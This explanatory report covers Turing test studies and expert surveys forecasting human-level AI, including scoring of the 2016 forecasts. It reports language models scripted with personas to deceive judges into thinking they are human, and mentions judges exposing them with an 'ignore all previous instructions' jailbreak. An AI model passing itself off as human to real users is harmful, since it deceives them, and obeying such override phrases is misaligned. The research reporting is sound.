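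Critics had two main objections. The first was that judges would excuse odd answers and gaps in knowledge from a child writing in a second language. But Turing said on the radio that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks", and Proudfoot thinks these could include posing as a foreigner. The second, stronger objection, which Temtsin and colleagues make, is that the organisers had turned Turing's prediction into a pass mark. Turing never said that fooling a third of the judges was enough, and judges who are right two-thirds of the time are doing clearly better than chance.

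The same result does arguably fulfil Turing's forecast for 2000, since 33% is above 30%. That would make the forecast 14 years too early. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provides firmer evidence from a public online test in which the best version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games. On that evidence, Turing was 23 years too early. Both 2014 and 2023 are well before 2052.

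### The three-party test of 2025

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen then moved to the three-party game. They released the results in 2025, and a journal published them, with a longer test added, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 psychology students at their own university and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competitor. Judges saw two chat windows and had five minutes to decide which one connected them to the person. The study produced 1,023 usable games, and a typical conversation had only eight messages.

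The main systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In some games, the researchers told the model only that it was in a Turing test, that it should convince the judge it was human, and what any participant would know. In others, they added a persona, telling it to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without a persona, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

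| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A machine passes this kind of test when judges fail to tell it from a human. Careless judges would fail with any machine, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Judges identified ELIZA as a machine about three-quarters of the time, so they were paying enough attention to catch a weak program. Judges in both groups also took GPT-4.5 with a persona for the human significantly more than 50% of the time, which random guessing cannot explain.

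ELIZA's score also shows how low Turing's 30% standard for 2000 was. Among the Prolific participants, this 1960s program came within three percentage points of it. ELIZA might have done worse with judges in the 1960s, because some judges in 2025 took it for a human when it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

Judges mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about topics such as jobs and daily activities, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, although Turing had imagined judges asking about chess and arithmetic. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style.

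The interrogators' most accurate methods, which they rarely used, were typing something bizarre and trying a "jailbreak", such as telling the partner to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about human experience, which Kapor had expected to expose a machine, were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind that they can easily imitate such answers. People have evidently written down more of this knowledge than Kapor thought. He may still be right about narrower kinds of experience. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

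The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, which raises the suspicion that it was a trick like Goostman's. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than a person half the time. Slang alone would probably not achieve that against students of the same age and university. But the human competitors had no coaching, and the researchers had chosen the persona because it did best out of five in an earlier trial. They showed that GPT-4.5 could pass with a good script, but it did not work out for itself how to seem human, even when told that this was the goal.

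### Longer and stricter tests

Five minutes split between two conversations is very short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15 minutes and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona, judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. In the five-minute test, LLaMa had scored 65% with Prolific participants. With about 150 games in each study, the nine-point fall could be chance, or the extra time could have helped the judges.

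Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. In their test, which had no time limit, interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, taking about 14 minutes on average. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why others have reported passes, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy in their own data, and GPT-5 passed at 15 minutes. The model and its instructions are a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and the researchers told it to write in formal language. Judges also identified GPT-4o nearly four times out of five in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games when it had no persona.

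In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran the longest games so far, in Finland, with no time limit. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it was trained on far less Finnish than English and because everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from written Finnish. They also let the model write its own persona, which avoids the objection about a researcher's script. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Many judges relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a real person, but they were right in two of the 23 rounds where they mentioned it.

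Although these games were long, judges asked only about five questions in each, and they were answering another player's questions at the same time. The software gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer, so that answer length would not reveal which player was the model. With only 33 decided verdicts, the true accuracy of such judges could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds.

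Nobody has yet published a controlled test in which judges question a current model for a full hour, and Jones and Bergen list this as future work. So no one has shown a machine passing the version that the AGI-09 organisers described. Given the results at 15 minutes and the progress since, a current model with a good persona would probably pass it with ordinary judges. It might not pass with judges who know the usual weaknesses of language models. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median date of May 2029 in October 2025.

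### Scoring the 2009 forecast

The AGI-09 medians for passing the Turing test were a 10% chance by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2040. If the probability rose evenly between those years, it grew by two percentage points a year and reached 20% in 2025. The pass was therefore early but not very surprising, since it fell between the two dates. The 20% is approximate because the even rise is a simplification and the medians combine different people's answers.

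This conclusion hardly depends on which version of the test is used. If the five-minute test of 2025 does not count and a machine passes an hour-long test in 2029, the same line gives a 28% chance of a pass by then, compared with 20% by 2025. A pass in 2029 would still be early and unsurprising. The forecast would look too optimistic only if no machine passed the hour-long test until after 2040.

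A score taken today depends much more on which version of the Turing test is used. The forecast of 20% by 2025 has a Brier score of 0.64 under a version that was passed by then and 0.04 under one that was not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 either way.

### Did the test become easy only once machines passed it?

People who work on AI often complain about the "AI effect", in which a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, somebody else writes a program that passes, and everyone then agrees that the test didn't need intelligence after all. This happened with chess, which computers turned out to play well by searching through moves.

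Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result of the Turing test "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. At the start of 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed a replacement in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* because he thought the traditional test could not reliably detect AGI. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that some people accept that language models have passed the test but deny that they are intelligent, while others deny that they have passed.

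The critics can reply that they, or people like them, raised the same objections long before. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of the field, imagined a machine that could fool the interrogator without thinking, by looking up every reply in an enormous table of prepared answers. The philosopher Ned Block published a similar argument in 1981. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, objected when people treated it as a candidate for the test. The demand for a longer test is also old. The bet's two-hour interviews date from 2002, and the AGI-09 organisers' one-hour test dates from 2009. Anyone who insists on those conditions now is applying a standard that was set in advance.

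However, most of these objections were about what a pass would mean, and few people predicted one soon. Shannon and McCarthy's table would be far too large to build, as Jack Copeland observes in his introduction to Turing's paper, so their argument gave no reason to expect an early date. It also doesn't describe language models, which compose their replies rather than look them up. The AGI-09 organisers did warn that the five-minute test might be easy, but they didn't say this of longer versions.

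The charge has more force on difficulty. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* reports that several AGI-09 respondents thought the Turing test might be harder than Nobel-quality science. One argued that a machine would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to pass, and another that it would need to fake human irrationality and emotion on top of everything a scientific AI could do. They were right that this was an obstacle. In Jones and Bergen's test, judges were especially accurate when they chose as human the partner who didn't know something an AI would know, and the models did much worse without a persona. But the respondents expected this pretending to be a hard research problem, and for short conversations a written instruction was enough.

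## How researchers' dates moved from 2016 to 2024, and how wording changes them

The AGI-09 organisers questioned 21 people once, but AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). The series is probably the best record of how researchers' expectations changed while the field sped up. The surveys also tested the effect of wording. Random groups of respondents made logically the same forecast in different formats and gave dates decades apart.

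### Who answered

For the first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to every author they could contact from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Later rounds surveyed more authors in the same way.

| Survey | Invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
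| June–August 2022 | A random half of authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Authors at top conferences and journals | 1,580 | – |

In 2023 AI Impacts first tried the survey on two small random groups, offering $50 to one and nothing to the other. The group offered $50 responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be more likely to take part.

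Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample as they had at the AGI conferences. But this means that most respondents were making a quick guess about something they had seldom considered.

The survey has far too many questions for anyone to answer in 15 minutes, so each person gets a random selection. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 for full automation of labour (FAOL, machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people). Random selection keeps each group representative of all respondents, but smaller groups give noisier dates. In 2016, some of the narrower tasks had only 24 answers, a tenth of the number in 2023.

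### The dates for human-level AI

The table shows the group forecasts from the first three surveys.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | – | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues reported two figures for the 2016 survey's forecast of full automation of labor (FAOL). Their 2017 paper gives the wait as 122 years in the body, which implies 2138, and as 120 years in the abstract, which implies 2136. Their later paper uses 2136.

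The 50% year for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, and then thirteen years earlier in the 14 months before the next survey. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which first gave the 2022 survey's date as 2059, points out that the expected wait had still fallen from 45 years to 37 over the first period.

Although the 50% year stayed at about 2060, this was a small shift towards earlier arrival. The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so they must have given it a chance of several percent of arriving before 2022. Once those years had passed without HLMI, the same beliefs would have implied a 50% year a little after 2061.

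The thirteen-year shift was almost certainly a real change of opinion. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. AI Impacts also invited authors from four more conferences and journals in 2023, which could have changed the result. But Grace and colleagues found that the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two conferences had opinions very similar to those of the whole sample.

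The FAOL dates are harder to trust. Between 2016 and 2022 they moved 26 years later, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. It is hard to think of any news about AI that would make researchers expect "every task" sooner but "every occupation" a generation later. Much of this movement is probably noise, because the FAOL curve rises so slowly. In Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 answers, it goes from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, a ten-point change in the respondents' average probability moves the 50% year by about two decades.

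Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues ran a separate survey in 2019, between the first two rounds. They sent questions to 2,652 authors from NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and ICML, and 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% year of 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every human task, which fits the lack of change between 2016 and 2022. The team also surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. Their 50% year for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

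In 2026 AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates for advanced AI had moved earlier again. At least one date, for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, had hardly moved. In 2023 respondents expected this by about 2050, some twenty years after they expected AI to write a bestselling novel. According to Todd, in December 2024 they expected it by about 2054.

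### Why most task dates moved later

Researchers also dated narrower tasks, such as transcribing speech or writing a history essay, and whether these dates moved earlier or later depended on which survey years were compared. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in identical words in 2022 and 2023. The dates moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of 1.0 year earlier. But when Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates and three had earlier ones. The dates for three of the four occupations in the survey (surgeon, retail salesperson and truck driver) had also moved later, while the date for "AI researcher" had moved earlier.

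Chance is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 18 dates had been equally likely to move either way, independently of the others, 15 or more would have moved later only about one time in 265. The tasks are related, so the true probability is higher, but something probably moved most of the dates in the same direction.

Part of the answer is that time had passed. Suppose someone in 2016 thinks a task has the same chance of becoming feasible in every year, and gives it a 50% chance by 2024, eight years away. If in 2022 she thinks the task still isn't feasible and has learned nothing else, her 50% year is again eight years away, in 2030. Her date has moved six years later, though she is no less confident in AI. Most of the 2016 task dates were less than ten years away, so a delay like this would be large by comparison.

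This explanation applies only to tasks that respondents believed were unsolved. By summer 2022, AI could arguably already do some of the tasks in the survey. OpenAI's Codex model had been writing short Python programs from English descriptions for about a year, but respondents still thought AI was years away from writing simple Python code. AI Impacts had kept all the 2016 tasks in the survey, whether or not its own researchers thought AI could already do them.

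Some respondents may have read the task strictly. The paper's short label for it is "Simple Python code given spec and examples", but Codex also learned from a vast number of other programs, so a careful reader could deny that it qualified. Waiting for a finished product would be too strict, because the survey asks only about feasibility.

Others probably didn't know what existing systems could do, or didn't think about it for long. A specialist in computer vision may not have followed progress in writing code. Some answers also show clear signs of haste. In 2023, 206 of 2,752 respondents gave at least one set of probabilities in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. AI Impacts removed those answers, but it couldn't remove careless guesses that happened to be consistent. Careless guesses are usually a mix of too early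 and too late, so the errors partly cancel out. But if a task is already feasible, no guess can be too early, so every mistake makes the group's date later.

The question format could also make the dates a few years later. Half the respondents gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they had no way to say that a task was already feasible. Even if they answered 100% for all three years, the fitted curve could cross 50% at any point in the first decade. If someone cautiously answers 90%, 99% and 100%, a simple curve through those points crosses 50% about three years ahead. The same answers would give a date around 2019 in a 2016 survey and around 2025 in a 2022 survey.

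All of these effects probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much each one did. A 50% year only two or three years after one of these surveys may mean little more than "about now", rather than a considered judgement that AI could not yet do the task.

This makes the changes from 2022 to 2023 more impressive. If researchers' beliefs had stayed the same, most of the dates would have moved later, because 14 more months had passed. Instead, the dates moved a year earlier on average. Some moved much further. AI Impacts reports that the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, and that the date for fully automating the work of AI researchers moved a quarter of a century earlier.

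### Asking for a year or for a probability

Respondents can express the same beliefs by naming the year for a set probability or the probability for a set year. Both formats should therefore produce the same curve, apart from chance differences between the two halves of the sample.

Researchers gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when asked to name years than when asked to give probabilities. In 2023, the forecast from those who named years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities. Adamczewski published the raw answers, which show the same gap before any curve-fitting. The median respondent who named years chose 5, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The median respondent who gave probabilities answered 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The chance of HLMI within 20 years was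 therefore 50% in one format and 30% in the other.

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers gave consistently later forecasts when asked how likely a milestone was by a fixed year than when asked for the year by which it had a fixed chance of happening. Psychologists had found differences between these formats before, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

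One plausible reason for the gap is that respondents treat the numbers in each question as reasonable. People asked for the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving must suppose that it will almost certainly arrive, so they pick a year in a future they can imagine, whereas those asked for its probability within ten years can simply give a small number. If this is right, many respondents have no settled forecast until they are asked for one.

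This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. But it casts little doubt on that change, because AI Impacts used the same two formats in the same proportions both times. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So the direction of change between surveys is more reliable than the date from any one survey.

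### Asking about tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The order is also odd, because respondents expected HLMI first. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls the HLMI definition "a very high bar" because it covers all tasks, including physical ones. Many of the things people do belong to no job, so FAOL might well come before HLMI, but it should not come later.

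Each respondent dated only one of the two milestones, so none of them had to face this contradiction. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One of the two differences they mention is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference could explain much of the gap only if researchers think a war or collapse that halts science is very likely.

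The second difference, which looks more important, is that respondents considered specific occupations before dating FAOL. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable and date that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind, perhaps a priest or a violin maker, and the date for all occupations could not logically be earlier than the date for that one. People who dated HLMI were not asked these questions first, and may have pictured a generally clever machine and overlooked the word "every".

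If so, researchers gave HLMI dates for something less demanding than the definition, and their FAOL dates may reflect how strange it feels to imagine a machine in one particular job. It isn't clear that either date is their true opinion.

AI Impacts also tried a third approach, which avoids dates, by asking respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If someone with six years in the field answers "a quarter", the remaining three quarters would take another 18 years at the same pace. The median result in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This calculation does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said the first half. However, a single area such as speech recognition may reach human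 level long before machines can do everything.

### Do harder definitions get later dates?

Grace and colleagues deliberately defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom, whose definition covered only most human professions. They noted that a looser definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Müller and Bostrom's respondents did give earlier dates than 2061, the date from the 2016 ESPAI, and so did the most-cited authors among them.

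Walsh's survey does not fit the pattern. His AI experts also gave 2061, although he used the easier definition. The two surveys differed in other ways, including how they combined the answers, so the exact match is a coincidence. But if experts paid close attention to the definition, Walsh's dates would probably have been clearly earlier.

His comparison between experts and non-experts is more reliable because both groups answered the same question. If one group had named years and the other had given probabilities, the difference in format could have caused much of the 22-year gap between the website readers and the AI experts. In the 2023 ESPAI, the format alone changed the answers by 17 years.

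Differences among researchers can be larger still. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The same pattern appeared in 2022 and 2023. Citation counts and years in the field made no clear difference in 2016. Where someone studied as an undergraduate is unlikely to give them much extra information about AI, so the 44-year gap probably reflects general attitudes to technology or different ways of answering surveys. The group's date therefore depends on who replies. In 2023, people with Asian first degrees were less likely than average to respond, so a representative sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

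### From individual answers to one curve

AI Impacts turns thousands of individual answers into one forecast in three steps.

1. It fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs of a year and a probability. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ, in which the chance of arrival t years ahead is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ). A computer picks the k and θ that make the squared gaps between the curve's cumulative probabilities and the person's own as small as possible.
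2. For each future year, it averages the cumulative probabilities from all the curves. If F₁(t) to Fₙ(t) are the probabilities that n people give to arrival within t years, the group's probability is (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.
3. It finds the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Suppose Ana gives a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 20. Ben gives the same probabilities for 20, 60 and 200 years. At 20 years Ana's probability is 90% and Ben's is 10%, so the average is 50% and the group's 50% year is 20 years ahead. (The fitted curves are slightly off at some of the points, so the calculated figure is about 19.) Averaging Ana's and Ben's 50% years would instead give 35.

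Ana thinks the milestone will almost certainly have arrived within 20 years and Ben thinks it almost certainly won't have, so neither considers 20 years an even bet. The averaged curve reaches a 10% chance at about 6 years and a 90% chance at about 120, a far wider range than Ana's. A group forecast can therefore be wide even when each person is quite sure, because they disagree with one another.

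If a third person, Carl, gives the same answers as Ben, the averaged curve reaches 50% at about 34 years, although two of the three people say 60. Researchers could instead take the median probability for each year. The median would always match Ben and Carl, so the group's 50% year would be 60 and Ana's opinion would have no effect. Which method is better depends on whether Ana knows something the others don't or is simply overconfident, and we can't tell which from their answers.

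Averaging the years directly would be useless, because AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years in the 2023 data and a few such answers dominate the mean. Among people who named years, Adamczewski's tables give a median of 70 years until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL), and a mean of about 784,000 years.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski used the 2023 data to test how much each of these choices matters. When he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, the group forecast barely changed, even though more than 15% of the gamma fits were very poor. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98%.

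His two larger changes were to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question, and to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

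The last column shows how strongly the choice of average can affect the result. The combined 80% year is seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone, even though the combined forecast includes the much later FAOL answers. With the mean, people who think a milestone is centuries away or impossible keep the average probability low for a very long time, which is why FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843. With the median, it doesn't matter how far away those people put the milestone, as long as they are in the minority.

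Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one combines years or probabilities. He is moderately confident about merging the two questions. Merging makes sense if both wordings distort the researchers' views by similar amounts in opposite directions. If one wording is much more misleading, the merged date of 2073 mixes a better answer with a worse one. Either way, merging hides the 69-year gap, which is among the survey's most informative results because it shows how loosely researchers hold these opinions.

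His other main recommendation, to show how much respondents disagree, is easier to accept. In his combined forecast, a quarter of the experts give less than a 1% chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2048, and another quarter give more than 60%. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, many answers are near zero and many others near 100%, with fewer in between, so the average is a moderate forecast that few respondents share.

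AI Impacts' charts show a sample of individual curves, but people who cite the survey usually quote a single year. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six quoted only the HLMI date, and one quoted both. Readers of those six would have learned that researchers expected human-level AI around 2047, but not that a second group in the same survey had put almost the same event in the next century.

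## How accurate the 2016 forecasts were when scored

The 2016 ESPAI is the easiest of the four surveys to check, because most of its dates for narrow tasks have passed. Two people compared those dates with what had happened by 2023, and both concluded that the surveyed researchers had forecast well. The survey's ten-year forecasts, which came due in mid-2026, look less accurate.

### How the Brier score works

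The Brier score of one forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the events.

Because errors are squared, one wrong forecast made with 90% confidence adds as much to the total score as 81 correct ones. Someone who always says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than someone who always says 50%.

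### Levermore's scoring

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Patrick Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the survey. He used only the answers from respondents who had named years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and took the median answer for each. The other respondents had given probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and none of those dates had arrived.

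He judged the tasks in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year of work, so he reasoned that anything labs had publicly done by February 2023 had been feasible a year earlier. He therefore compared his judgments with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey, around the start of 2022. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to meet about 9 of the 32 milestones by then, and he judged that it had met 10.

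To get a Brier score, Levermore rounded each forecast to one of the three probabilities in the question. If the median respondent gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he scored it as 10%. His published figures are enough to rebuild the result:

| Forecast after rounding | Tasks | Met | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
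| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. Most of the error comes from the six tasks that AI did even though the forecast gave them only a 10% chance: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open question, explaining a game program's moves, and turning a video of a scene into a realistic video from another angle.

### What the comparisons test

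Levermore also scored altered versions of the forecasts that kept the order of the tasks and changed only the pace. The score would have been 0.26 if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. Both are worse than the original 0.21, so the experts seem to have had the general speed of progress about right.

This result depends partly on the rounding, which can move a forecast from 50% to 10% when its date shifts by a few months. Drawing straight lines between each task's three points avoids such jumps and gives scores of about 0.22 for the real forecasts, 0.23 for the later dates and 0.25 for the earlier ones. The real dates still do best, but they barely beat dates 1.5 times later.

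For his last comparison, Levermore shuffled the dates among the tasks, so that poker might get the date for folding laundry. This keeps the overall pace and tests whether the experts knew which tasks would come sooner. He shuffled only once, and the shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, which is worse than the average of about 0.27 over all possible shuffles, so the comparison overstates the experts' skill. About one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the real forecasts.

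The score of 0.21 is also close to the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. When a reader raised this, Levermore replied that respondents had to work with 10%, 50% and 90%, and that picking among those at random would score 0.36 on average. That is true, but random answers are very easy to beat. A forecaster who knew only that about 9 of the 32 tasks would be met, and gave every task the same 28%, would score 0.22. The experts predicted the total well, but their opinions about individual tasks barely improved the score.

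### Alexander's reading

Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), graded the same 32 tasks with the help of three judges. He compared the year AI first did each task with the median 50% year. By his count, the experts had put six milestones too early and six too late, and only one had fallen outside their 90% range. The exception was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure AI would do by 2022. He found it hard to conclude anything "other than 'just right'" about whether the experts had underestimated or overhyped progress.

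He was most impressed by the forecast for when AI could write a high-school history essay that would get high marks. The experts' date was 2023, the same year he judged that AI did it. However, this date also comes only from respondents who had named years. Those asked for probabilities gave AI a 25% chance of doing it within ten years, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). When Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers, they got a 50% chance by 2026.

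Alexander wrote that he would be in awe of the experts if he had not seen the 2022 survey, in which respondents predicted that AI was still years away from some milestones it had already reached. For example, they expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. All three of Alexander's judges thought a program called Pluribus had reached that level in 2019, when it beat professionals, including a World Series champion.

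Respondents may have found it strange to be asked about finished tasks and assumed the question meant something harder. Alexander therefore also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The 2022 respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. Across the finished tasks and these five, nine milestones came earlier than the respondents expected and none came later. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date.

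His explanation is that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for how hard a task feels: about three for an easy one, five to ten for a medium one, and fifty for a hard one. People who do this will give much the same answers in any year. In 2016 the medium tasks really were five to ten years away, so the answers looked prescient. By 2022 those tasks were months away or already done.

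This fits Levermore's numbers rather well. If respondents had little idea which of the medium tasks would come first but guessed a sensible timeframe for the group as a whole, we would expect their total to be accurate and their forecasts for individual tasks to be weak. It does not prove that the 2016 panel was lucky, because only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part before.

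### Objections to the scoring

Thirty-two tasks are a small sample, and only eight had forecasts of 50% or more. The tasks are also related. ChatGPT alone accounted for several of Levermore's ten successes, so he would have counted fewer if OpenAI had released it a few months later.

Levermore also made the judgements himself, and many were close calls. Changing the verdict on any of the 24 tasks with a 10% forecast moves the score by 0.025. His first version gave a score of 0.19. He then changed StarCraft to unmet and the task of explaining a game program's moves to met, which raised the score to 0.21. The whole rise came from the second change, because StarCraft had a 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task is met.

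Readers disputed several more of Levermore's verdicts. He had marked the translation milestone as unmet, but one reader thought ChatGPT already translated as well as an amateur bilingual. Others questioned his decision to mark the transcription milestone as met, because they doubted that any system could transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person. To test the history essay milestone, one reader asked ChatGPT how the whaling industry had affected the industrial revolution, and a history teacher gave the answer 5 out of 9. Levermore later said that GPT-4, which came out two weeks after his post, probably met the essay standard.

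If he had counted both the essay and translation milestones as met, the score would have been 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. His 90% range for the number of milestones met was 7 to 15. Within that range, the score could be anywhere from about 0.14 to about 0.34, depending on which tasks changed.

The final objection is that labs do not attempt every task they could do or publish every success. Levermore accepted that this made his count too low. He guessed that top labs, had they seriously tried, would have had a 40–50% chance of managing two of four unmet tasks: Angry Birds, learning half of all Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry, and winning at Go after as little practice as a human. This would hardly affect his score, because he had rounded the first three to 50%.

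### The language, coding and game tasks in December 2026

The table updates the verdicts for 21 of the tasks. The first column of dates comes from respondents who named years, and the second combines both question formats. "Not shown" means no public result clearly meets the description, though some of those tasks may well be feasible.

| Task | 50% year, years named | 50% year, combined | Status |
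|---|---|---|---|
| Answer easily googled factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | Met 2022 |
| Write a high-marked history essay | 2023 | 2026 | Met 2023 |
| Translate like an amateur bilingual | 2023 | 2024 | Met since 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2024 | Met 2022 or soon after |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | Met 2022 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | Met 2022 |
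| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2025 | Probably met |
| Do telephone banking | 2022 | 2024 | Unclear |
| Learn a language from subtitled films | 2026 | 2026 | Not shown |
| Decode a new language from one document | 2036 | 2033 | Not shown |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | Not shown |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 | Met 2022 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2024 | Met 2021 |
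| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | Met 2019 |
| Explain a game program's moves | 2026 | 2026 | Met 2022 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | Probably met 2020 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2019 | Not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2021 | 2022 | Not shown |
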